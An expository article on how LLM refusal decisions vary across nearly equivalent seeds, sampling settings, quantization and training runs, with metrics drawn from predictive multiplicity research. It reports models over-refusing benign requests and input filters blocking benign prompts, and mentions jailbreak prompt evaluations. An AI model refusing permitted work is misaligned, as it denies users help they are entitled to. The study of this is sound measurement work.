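# Arbitrariness in AI Refusal Decisions Across Nearly Equivalent Models and Settings

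## Refusals and what makes two configurations nearly equivalent

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies that release such models as assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A model's refusal decision is whether it declines or carries out a given request, and many studies add partial compliance as a third label. A model can make different decisions on the same request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked Anthropic's Opus 5 four times which advertising agency now in business is "most complacent about problems it has known about for years". Each attempt used a fresh conversation with the same instructions and the default settings. Two other models, acting as judges, labelled three of the four replies as refusals.

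The question is borderline because an answer would judge a real business negatively when the model has little to base that judgment on, not because anything in the question is dangerous. Responses to some other requests vary more. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) describes a request for a copyrighted passage that drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers in twenty runs. Those runs differed only in temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, and in the seed, the number that starts the random process.

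A configuration consists of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), random seeds, sampling settings, numerical precision and serving software, which together determine how the model answers a request. Two configurations are nearly equivalent when their average scores agree within a stated tolerance, so that nobody has a performance reason to prefer either. A flip occurs when changing only the configuration changes whether the model refuses a given request.

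### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used a public recipe that illustrates the usual steps. Each of their base models was trained on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments). In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate example answers, some of them from three public safety datasets. Direct preference optimization then shifted the models toward the better of two answers to the same request. The result is a tendency to refuse certain requests, which the model has to extend to requests unlike any in its training data. Researchers have not settled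 whether the base model already has some internal mechanism for refusing.

To answer a request, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token. A refusal is generated like any other text, and much depends on how it opens. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) therefore measures refusal with a continuous score, the probability that a small Llama model starts its reply with "I can't". About 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 replies open this way. The score is only a fair predictor of refusal. Given one refused and one answered request, it ranks the refused one higher about 76% of the time.

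A reply can start to give the substance of what the user wanted and then decline, and the labelling guide in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has a separate field for such replies. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and part of the decision to refuse forms during that reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated several chains of thought for each prompt and several final answers from each chain. In all four models tested, the refusal decision varied much less when the chain was held fixed. Two runs that reason differently can therefore end differently.

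Many products also filter the model's input or output. On 7,664 benchmark prompts, Jordan found that the provider's input filter stopped 794 before Opus 5 could answer, while the model wrote 790 refusals. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their makers had labelled benign. Two of the six models in that comparison had no input blocks. A user sees a refusal either way, but a filter has its own threshold, and we learn little about the filter from an experiment that varies only the language model's seed.

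### The decision margin

The decision margin is how strongly a model favours refusing a given request over complying with it, or the reverse. A disturbance that is small compared with the margin does not change the decision, but when the margin is close to zero, almost any disturbance can change it.

The clearest demonstration comes from single tokens, where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a half-billion-parameter model on fixed passages of text, processing each passage first alone and then in a batch of 32. Batching changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Over 32,640 steps, the top-ranked token changed 62 times, always among the 4.3% of steps (1,405) with the smallest gaps. A control that repeated the solo run produced no changes.

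That result came from a small model on ordinary text, and the evidence about refusals is more limited but consistent with it. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites work by Razan and Shivam on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. In that work, the refusals that failed at 4 bits were the ones that had been weakest in the full-precision model. For reward models, which score answers during post-training, *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that 88.9% to 100% of the comparisons flipped by quantization had a margin less than twice the typical size of the disturbance. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the harmless prompts that an intervention caused the model to refuse were closer to a classifier's threshold than those that still got a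 helpful answer.

One changed token can change everything after it, so the wording of replies varies far more often than the decision to refuse or comply. In repeated temperature-zero runs for *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were character-for-character identical, while the refusal label changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

### The Rashomon effect

Equally good models can disagree about individual cases. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a killing. As Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi recount in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), Breiman pointed out that one problem can have a whole set of good models with similar error rates. This is now called the Rashomon set, defined as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's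 error. Two models that each get 80 cases in 100 right may agree on every case or disagree on as many as 40.

In 2020 Marx, Calmon and Ustun wrote about predictive multiplicity, their term for conflicting predictions from equally accurate models. Early applications were to models that score people's risk of reoffending or defaulting on a loan. A lender's model might reject an applicant whom an equally accurate model would accept, even though the lender has no reason to prefer the model it uses. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces such alternatives to choices made while building a model and to chance in training, including random seeds. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), training a neural network with new starting weights or a new order of the data typically yields a different network with nearly identical performance.

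Researchers extended the idea to language models by training the same model several times from different seeds. Chang and colleagues note that none of these earlier studies included a model trained to refuse. A credit model with fixed weights gives the same applicant the same score each time, so a conflict requires a second trained model. But a chatbot can both refuse and answer the same request without any change to its weights, so the configurations compared have to include different ways of running a model as well as different ways of training it.

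### Three grades of equivalence

The strictest case of near-equivalence is the same weights run differently. Two sampling seeds at one temperature are equivalent by construction, since nobody can say beforehand which will do better. The same is true of runs that differ only in which other requests share the batch. Changing the temperature or precision can shift the averages, so equivalence in those cases has to be measured. Averages stay nearly constant across plain repeats. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the flips in the two directions almost cancelled, and the main averaged score moved by only 0.01 to 0.06.

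It is harder to measure how often single decisions change under this strict standard. Jordan took prompts that a model had refused once and that benchmarks do not class as harmful, and gave the model each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts then received a mixture of refusals and other replies. These figures give an order of magnitude at best, because every model's share rises above 20% under the most permissive way of handling replies on which the judges disagreed. Judges can also record changes that did not happen. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) manually reviewed 63 apparent changes and found that 17 were real. The rest were artefacts of automatic scoring, such as a reworded refusal counted as a change.

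Under a looser standard, two models are nearly equivalent if they share a training recipe and differ only in seed. Chang and colleagues built 150 models of a billion parameters each, from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two post-training seeds per base model. They ran 3,212 adversarial prompts twenty times on every model and correlated the per-prompt non-refusal rates between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in post-training seed, 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 when the pretraining data differed as well. Models that differ only in seed are still only approximately equivalent, because a model's average non-refusal rate typically differed by 3.44 percentage points from the average for its dataset. Calling two such models equally safe therefore means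 tolerating a difference of several points. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones.

The loosest standard is a tie on a benchmark between models that may share nothing else. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, a test that spans 14 disciplines. Pairs of models gave different answers to between 16% and 76% of the questions, and even the pairs closest in accuracy disagreed substantially. These disagreements are about facts and reasoning, however, and a tie on such a test does not show whether two developers meant their models to refuse the same things, which often they did not. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put the same 141 biology prompts to 19 models and measured refusal rates from under 1% to about 95%. The models at the two ends of that range are not equivalent for a biologist's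 purposes. The definition that Ganesh and colleagues propose addresses this problem by allowing several performance measures, each with its own tolerance. For refusals, one of those measures ought to be the refusal rate.

Rewording the request differs from changing the configuration because it changes the input. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several models falsely refused a task about offensive language more often when the prompt did not force them to answer, but the wording made little or no difference on a test of inference between sentences. Some rewordings also change what the user is asking for. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the refusal disappeared in 263 cases, and a sensible policy might well treat the two versions differently. Conflicts between paraphrases, or prompt multiplicity, therefore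 raise the question of which wordings count as the same request, which does not arise when only the configuration changes.

### Error, randomness and arbitrariness

A refusal decision is an error if it is wrong under the developer's policy, random if it varies from run to run, and arbitrary if it varies for no reason that counts under the policy.

The advertising question shows that error and randomness are different problems. Opus 5's three refusals were errors if the policy allows opinions about companies. If it forbids unsupported accusations against named businesses, the refusals were correct and a reply that picked an agency would be the error. The decisions vary by the same amount under either policy. A decision can also be stable and wrong, just as an unstable model sometimes gets the right answer by luck. Most of the first refusals that Jordan checked recurred when the prompt was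 repeated, and wherever the benchmark's benign label is right, a refusal that always recurs is a mistake that more consistency would entrench.

Whether a variation is arbitrary depends on its cause. Ganesh and colleagues sort developers' choices into intentional ones, made with knowledge of their effect; conventional ones, made from habit or convenience; and arbitrary ones, such as a random seed, whose effect on the finished model nobody can predict. If a model starts refusing a request because its developer added safety data on that subject, the change has a reason, unlike a refusal that occurs at seed 42 but not at seed 43. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that most real choices are mixtures of these kinds. Speed is a good reason for an operator to pick a batch size, but it doesn't justify answering one user and refusing another. A decision-maker may also randomise deliberately, so that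 many institutions using similar models do not all turn away the same people.

Refusals can also be arbitrary without looking random to users. Suppose a company pretrains one model, runs it at temperature zero and removes the numerical noise, so that every user who sends a given request gets the same refusal. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that a model from another pretraining run on the same data would have answered some of those requests. No one could identify which ones by resending them to the released model, however many times.

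## How disagreement between equivalent models is measured

To measure disagreement we need a set of models to compare. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start with a baseline model h₀ and admit every model h that satisfies

error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

where error is the share of cases a model gets wrong and ε is the tolerance. The models that pass form the Rashomon set of h₀. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, multiply instead, so a model passes if its error is at most (1 + ε) times that of a reference model. If the reference is wrong in 20% of cases, a tolerance of 0.05 admits models with up to 25% error under the first definition and 21% under the second.

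There is no standard way to choose ε. Marx and colleagues want it large enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment, and they suggest using a confidence interval as a guide. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, note that the interval narrows with roughly the square root of the number of test cases. If a model errs on 20% of 400 requests, its 95% interval is about four percentage points either way, so a test of that size gives little reason to prefer that model to one that errs on 23%.

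For simple linear models, Marx and colleagues can search the whole set of equivalent models exactly. Neural networks are too complicated for that, so researchers usually retrain the model with new seeds and discard the runs that score worse than the tolerance allows. Gomez and colleagues kept 35 of 40 retrained toxicity classifiers this way. Hsu and Calmon warn that any such sample understates the disagreement, because the missing models can only add conflicts. They propose adjusting a model's weights to change its score on one case as much as possible while keeping its overall loss within the tolerance. This tests whether some acceptable model would decide the case differently, while retraining measures how often the developer's own procedure would have done so, which seems closer to what a refused user would want to know.

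The sample of models may not have to be large. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small sets closely matched a result computed from about two million decision trees, provided that they varied the training data as well as the model's parameters. The number of models that pass the filter is a poor guide to how much they disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, which used pools of 100 retrained networks, changing the starting weights often left fewer models in the set than changing the data order did, but those models disagreed more.

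### A worked example

The table below shows the decisions of five invented configurations, A to E, on ten requests. The policy is to refuse requests 1 to 5 and answer requests 6 to 10. The last three columns, which the following paragraphs explain, count a partial answer as compliance.

| Request | Policy | A | B | C | D | E | Pairwise disagreement | Self-consistency | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
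| 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | refuse | partial | refuse | partial | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | refuse | partial | partial | refuse | partial | refuse | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | answer | refuse | answer | refuse | refuse | answer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
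| 7 | answer | answer | refuse | answer | answer | answer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer | refuse | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | answer | answer | partial | answer | answer | answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | | | | | | | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Each configuration wrongly answers one request and wrongly refuses another. With A as the baseline, all five belong to the Rashomon set even at a tolerance of zero.

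### Counting contested requests

Marx and colleagues introduced two measures that compare the set with its baseline. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set departs from the baseline:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

There are n cases, xᵢ is one of them, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum runs over the models in the set. Discrepancy reverses the order of the sum and the maximum:

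discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy is therefore the largest share of decisions that could change if a single other model replaced the baseline, while ambiguity can include conflicts with many different models. In the table, at least one configuration differs from A on each of requests 4 to 8, so ambiguity is 50%. B and C each differ from A on two requests, D on none and E on four, so discrepancy is 40%.

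Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. Marx and colleagues construct four equally accurate classifiers for 100 data points such that any two differ on only 50 points, but every point is classified differently by at least two of the four. On a real dataset about reoffending, they found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted it on over 17% of people (discrepancy), while the choice of model affected predictions for 44% (ambiguity). The two measures can also rank datasets differently. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), data on rearrests had the highest discrepancy and data on apnea had the highest ambiguity.

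Accuracy limits discrepancy. Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no case only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues write this limit as 2 × error(h₀) + ε. For the table, the limit is 40%, and E reaches it.

Researchers who study software updates call the same measure predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines churn as the share of cases that two models, trained one after the other on modified data, decide differently. If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn can be as low as 1%, when the update only corrects mistakes, or as high as 19%, when the two models never err on the same case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that accuracy does not determine where in that range an update falls. In the table, accuracy stays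 the same whether D or E replaces A, but churn is zero with D and 40% with E.

*Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* compared multiplicity and churn on real datasets and concluded that they measure distinct kinds of arbitrariness. For chatbots, churn also includes changes the developer made on purpose.

Gomez and colleagues drop the baseline. Their measure, which they call arbitrariness, is the share of cases on which any two models in the set conflict:

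arbitrariness = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h₁(xᵢ) ≠ h₂(xᵢ) for some h₁, h₂ in the set]

Arbitrariness equals ambiguity when the set includes the baseline, because if two models disagree with each other, one of them must disagree with the baseline. Arbitrariness is 50% in the table. The flip rate is arbitrariness computed over configurations.

### Measuring how evenly the decisions split

A request that one configuration in a hundred refuses raises the flip rate by as much as a request that splits the configurations in half. Pairwise disagreement tells the two apart. It is the share of pairs of models that decide a case differently. If k of M configurations refuse a request,

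pairwise disagreement = 2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1))

Three of the five configurations refuse request 4, so the value is 12/20, or 0.6. Only one refuses request 7, which gives 8/20, or 0.4. The mean over all ten requests is 0.26, so two configurations drawn at random disagree on 26% of the requests on average.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure agreement instead. With B models, of which B₀ give one answer and B₁ the other,

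self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Cooper and colleagues measure self-consistency, which is one minus pairwise disagreement. They train each model on a fresh resample of the training data and keep all of them, regardless of accuracy. When they trained 101 models to predict reoffending, about half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, which made the prediction effectively a coin toss.

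Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extended self-consistency to Rashomon sets and proved how low its average can fall. Their models, built from data on 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons, can agree far more than in that worst case. Models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore conflict as severely as those in the table, but near-equal accuracy does not make such conflicts likely.

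Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of runs that agree with the most common label. For request 4 it is 3/5, or 0.6, and the mean over the table is 0.84. Larsen calls a request unstable when the index is below 0.8, as it is for requests 4, 5 and 6. The index is easy to explain, but it doesn't reflect how the remaining runs divide. For example, it is 0.6 for twenty runs with 12 refusals and 8 full answers, and also for twenty runs with 12 refusals, 4 partial answers and 4 full answers. Pairwise disagreement is 0.51 in the first case and 0.59 in the second.

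### Rashomon capacity

All of these measures work on decisions, although a model often produces a probability first. Hsu and Calmon object that turning probabilities into decisions can exaggerate a conflict, since scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly the same but fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Their alternative, Rashomon capacity, uses the probabilities directly:

capacity(x) = 2^C, where C = max over w of [ min over q of Σₕ wₕ · KL(h(x) ‖ q) ]

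Here h(x) is the set of probabilities that model h gives to the possible labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution is from another. For any weighting w of the models, the inner step finds the distribution q with the smallest average distance from them. The outer step picks the weighting that makes this average distance as large as possible. Capacity is 1 when all models give identical probabilities. It reaches its maximum, the number of labels, when for every label some model gives it probability 1.

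Suppose that the configurations that refused request 4 had a 0.51 probability of refusing it and the others had a 0.49 probability, while for request 6 the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. The two requests look equally bad in the table, and capacity computed from the decisions is 2 for both, but capacity computed from the probabilities is about 1.0002 for request 4 and 1.44 for request 6. Hsu and Calmon prove that computing the capacity for a case never requires more models than there are labels, so adding configurations with probabilities between these extremes would change neither figure. They also acknowledge that capacity can look small even when the scores differ greatly, as 1.44 does here, where the maximum is 2.

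For a chatbot that samples its replies, the natural score is the probability of refusal, which can be estimated from repeated runs. Two configurations that refuse a request with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 give users almost the same chance of refusal, even though one run from each will conflict about half the time. At temperature zero, however, a tiny difference in score can decide whether every user gets a refusal, so measures based on decisions suit that setting better.

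### Why a flip rate needs the number of runs

Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time. The chance that 20 independent runs all refuse is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so a test with 20 runs has a 64% chance of recording at least one flip. For the same model, that chance is 23% with five runs and over 99% with 100. Pairwise disagreement, the chance that two runs give different decisions, is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, and its expected value is the same however many runs there are.

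A flip rate from 20 runs is not comparable with one from five. With many runs, the flip rate also stops distinguishing mild instability from severe, because a request refused 95% of the time flips in nearly every test, as does one refused half the time. The early convergence seen with small Rashomon sets does not apply here. The classifiers in those sets give one fixed answer per case, whereas a language model sampled without restrictions gives every word a nonzero probability, so almost any request would flip eventually.

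The Safety Stability Index has a milder version of the problem. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time, the true index is 0.5, but at least three of any five runs will agree, so the expected index over five runs is 0.69. With a single run, the index is always 1. Studies that report the index therefore also need to state the number of runs.

### Separating a model difference from sampling noise

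If two configurations each answer a request once and disagree, the cause may be a real difference between them or random sampling. If the first refuses with probability p and the second with probability q, a run from each conflicts with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the first configuration conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two within-configuration rates from the rate between configurations leaves (p − q)², which is zero when the configurations are identical. With refusal probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, runs from different configurations conflict 18.5% of the time, but 17.5 of those percentage points are sampling noise, the average rate at which two runs of the same configuration conflict.

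Chang and colleagues faced the same problem in their correlations, because with only 20 replies per prompt even two identical models would not have correlated perfectly. They used a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐρᵦ)

The observed correlation is r, and ρₐ and ρᵦ are the reliabilities of the two models' measurements. To find a model's reliability, Chang and colleagues correlated the non-refusal rates from its odd-numbered replies with those from its even-numbered ones. Each half holds only ten replies, so they adjusted this correlation upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a half-sample correlation s into 2s/(1 + s). If s is 0.8 for both models, each has a reliability of 0.89, and an observed correlation of 0.80 between them becomes 0.90. The correlations from Chang and colleagues in the previous section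 already include this correction.

A corrected correlation measures whether two models have higher non-refusal rates on the same prompts, not how often they disagree. It would be perfect even if one model's non-refusal rate were exactly half the other's on every prompt. The plainest harmful requests also raise the correlation, because nearly all models refuse them.

Noise also inflates measured instability when researchers use the same runs to pick the most unstable requests and to report how unstable they are, since some of those requests were picked by chance. Chang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using half of a model's replies to choose the prompts that most often broke it and the other half to score it.

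### Separating a model difference from judge error

A judge that labels the same text inconsistently will record flips that didn't happen, and even a small error rate adds up over repeated runs. If a model always refuses and the judge mislabels 1% of replies at random, running each request 20 times will show a false flip for about 18% of requests.

Researchers can check whether the judge is inconsistent by having it label identical text more than once. Larsen took the requests whose five temperature-zero replies were identical and checked whether the judge had given those replies different labels. It had done so for one of 643 requests with a Llama model and nine of 154 with a Qwen model. At least nine of the Qwen model's 81 apparent flips at temperature zero therefore came from the judge. The true number may be higher, because the check covers only requests whose replies all matched. The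 judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent. Giving identical replies a single label would remove these errors, but not the judge's inconsistency on replies that differ by a word.

Only comparison with human labels, not relabelling, can catch a judge that makes the same mistake every time. By the labels of the main judge that Chang and colleagues used, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts was 0.528. An audit against human labels lowered that estimate to 0.278. Their comparison between models held up better. Two of the authors labelled 1,200 replies from four models without seeing the judge's labels. By their labels, the correlation between models that shared a pretraining run was 0.156 higher than between models that did not. By the judge's labels for the same replies, the difference was 0.203.

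### What to do with partial compliance

So far the table has counted partial answers as compliance. Other rules give other results for the same fifty replies.

| Partial answer counts as | Flip rate | Mean pairwise disagreement | Mean stability index | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compliance | 50% | 26% | 0.84 | 20% for all five |
| refusal | 40% | 18% | 0.90 | 20% for B, 10% for the rest |
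| its own label | 60% | 30% | 0.82 | depends on how the policy treats partial answers |

Giving partial answers their own label can never lower the flip rate, because merging two labels can hide a conflict but cannot create one. Which two-label rule gives the lower rate depends on whether partial answers are more often paired with refusals or with full answers. Compared with counting them as compliance, counting them as refusals removes the conflicts on requests 4 and 5, where the alternative was a refusal, and adds one on request 9, where the alternative was a full answer. In Larsen's data, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% with partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% with them counted as refusals.

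The rule also affects which configurations are equivalent. When partial answers count as refusals, B makes twice as many mistakes as A and drops out of a Rashomon set with zero tolerance. Only requests 6 and 8 flip among the remaining four configurations, so the flip rate falls to 20%.

Some studies classify replies differently. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses the labels refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. A hedged reply that leaves out the dangerous details could count as safe compliance. A change from safe to unsafe compliance would register as a conflict even though neither reply is a refusal, so a flip rate based on these labels measures more than the refusal decision.

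### What "equally accurate" should mean for refusals

A model can fail by complying with a request that the policy forbids or by refusing one that the policy allows, which is called over-refusal. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of failure. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, one model might comply with 20 of the harmful requests and answer all the benign ones, while another might refuse all the harmful requests and 20 of the benign ones. Both would be 90% accurate, but nearly all developers would prefer one to the other.

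Matching the overall refusal rate as well does not solve the problem. A perfect model refuses half of that test, and so does a model that refuses 80 harmful and 20 benign requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* assesses the two failures separately for this reason. The definition of Ganesh and colleagues, which allows several performance measures, can do the same. Two configurations would be nearly equivalent if

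|unsafe compliance rate₁ − unsafe compliance rate₂| ≤ ε₁ and |over-refusal rate₁ − over-refusal rate₂| ≤ ε₂

with a further condition for the quality of the answers they do give. All five configurations in the table pass at zero tolerance when partial answers count as compliance, because each complies with one of the five forbidden requests and refuses one of the five permitted ones.

Separate tolerances for unsafe answers and over-refusals prevent fewer errors of one kind from offsetting more of the other. A single total weighted by severity would allow this. If one unsafe answer counts as much as ten over-refusals, a model with one more unsafe answer and ten fewer over-refusals gets the same total, though its users would notice the difference. The choice between the two methods is likely to affect the results, since *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* found that ambiguity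 and discrepancy vary considerably with the performance measure used to define the set of equivalent models.

Both error rates require a correct answer for each request, but people often disagree about the correct answer to borderline requests. Measures of disagreement between models do not require one, so a developer could establish that models are equivalent on requests where the policy is clear, then measure their disagreement on requests where it is unclear.

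### Measurements on chat models so far

No published study appears to have built a Rashomon set of chat models trained to refuse and computed these measures on it. Larsen's flip rates and stability index compare runs of the same weights. Gomez and colleagues retrained toxicity classifiers, which do not answer requests. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) studies equally good fine-tuned language models, but only on predictions from tables of data. It reports that a model's own confidence is not enough to tell whether the other models would agree with it, so estimating multiplicity from a single chatbot's refusal probabilities may be unreliable.

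*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned chat models with five seeds each and compared their overall harmfulness scores. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Those scores are too far apart for the two models to count as equivalent under any tight tolerance, and an overall score does not show which requests the models treated differently.

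Chang and colleagues come closest to measuring this disagreement, but they report correlations and how well attacks transfer between models. They have released the judge's labels for every prompt and model. Their prompts include 1,240 plainly harmful requests and 1,774 benign ones, enough to estimate both error rates, discard models outside a tolerance, and compute pairwise disagreement among the rest. The result would apply only to models of a billion parameters or fewer, and it would be affected by labeling errors because the judge tends to miss refusals.

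## Training runs that differ only in random seed

The seed determines which random numbers a program draws when it trains a neural network. In pretraining, it sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. The order matters because the program adjusts the weights after each batch of text, so each batch's effect depends on the batches before it. Post-training starts from the weights of a finished base model, so in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, the post-training seed set only the order of the examples. When Gomez and colleagues turned language models into toxicity classifiers, the seed also set the starting weights of the new layer that outputs the classification.

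### Why a fixed seed does not reproduce a model

A developer who repeats a training run with the same seed, code and data usually gets a different model. As with batching, graphics processors (GPUs) may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

Chang and colleagues measured how quickly such differences grow. They trained three copies of a billion-parameter model from identical starting weights and with the same seed. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed between copies, by about 2.5 parts in a million. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. They suspect that the attention mechanism causes the differences because it adds up some of its training signals in no fixed order, but they did not isolate the cause. They had not turned on any setting that forces a fixed order.

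Over a full pretraining run, copies trained from the same seed end up almost as far apart as models with different seeds. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from its original seed, for 69,369 steps each time. The final weights of each repeat differed from the original's by about 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. In a 2021 experiment on image classifiers, Summers and Dinneen found that changing just one bit of one starting weight produced about as much variation in final performance as any other source of randomness they tried.

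### Agreement across pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues compared 150 models built from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset that differ only in seed. Each base model went through the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time. The models answered each prompt twenty times at temperature 1.0, and a judge model, WildGuard, labelled each reply as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its replies not labelled as refusals.

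This design gives 75 pairs of models that share a pretraining run, 300 that share only the data and 10,800 that share neither. On the adversarial prompts, the average correlation was 0.984 for the first group, 0.811 for the second and 0.779 for the third. A new pretraining run therefore lowered the average by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The lowest correlation within a pretraining run was 0.966, above the highest between runs on the same data, which was 0.857. The three averages ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets.

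Unusual training data can have a larger effect. Models trained on a dataset of only the top 3% of documents, according to a quality filter, had an average correlation of 0.647 with models trained on other data.

The comparison so far used only one run per seed, so it could not separate the effect of the seed from that of the particular run. Chang and colleagues therefore gave their two repeated runs the same safety training and compared them with the original and with each other. The table shows the correlations for the dataset they studied most closely.

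| What the two models share | Adversarial prompts | Plainly harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 | 0.899 | 0.819 |
| Data only | 0.814 | 0.890 | 0.851 |

On adversarial prompts, reusing the seed produced only about 18% of the extra agreement that comes from sharing a run. On benign prompts, runs with the same seed agreed less than runs with different seeds. The benign result comes from very few base models and may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that reusing a seed increases agreement.

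Two further runs combined the starting weights from one seed with the data order from another. On adversarial prompts, the correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. A developer who lost a model's weights but kept its seed, code and data therefore could not expect to restore its refusals by retraining it.

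Post-training is much more reproducible than pretraining. Chang and colleagues repeated post-training for twelve of their models, with the same base models and seeds, changing only how the work was split across GPUs. The refusal patterns of the original and retrained models had a correlation of 0.9999 after correction for sampling noise. Changing the order of post-training examples has a small effect compared with a new pretraining run, probably because both versions start from the same base model and post-training changes it only slightly.

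### How many decisions change

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often a user would get a different decision. Suppose that two models have the same mean non-refusal rate μ and that their rates vary across prompts with the same variance V. If r is the corrected correlation between the models, then

chance that two replies from one model conflict = 2(μ(1 − μ) − V)

extra chance if the replies come from different models = 2V(1 − r)

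For the dataset in the table, μ on the adversarial prompts is 0.49 and V is about 0.115 once sampling noise is removed. Two replies from one model to the same prompt therefore conflict about 27% of the time. That rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points if the second reply comes from a model with a different post-training seed, and by about 4.3 points if it comes from a model from a different pretraining run.

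Random sampling causes most of the disagreement between single replies in this experiment, which used a high temperature and prompts that many models find hard to classify. The training run still has a considerable effect on how likely a model is to refuse a given prompt. An extra 4.3 points of disagreement means that two pretraining runs typically differ by about 21 percentage points in that probability. Two post-training seeds typically differ by about 6 points.

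Chang and colleagues also took the prompts that one model answered at least 90% of the time and counted how many a second model answered at least that often. The share was 75.0% for a second model from the same pretraining run, 60.9% for one from another run on the same data, and 58.7% for one trained on other data. Some of this drop is sampling noise, since a model with a true answer rate near 90% can score above or below the threshold by chance.

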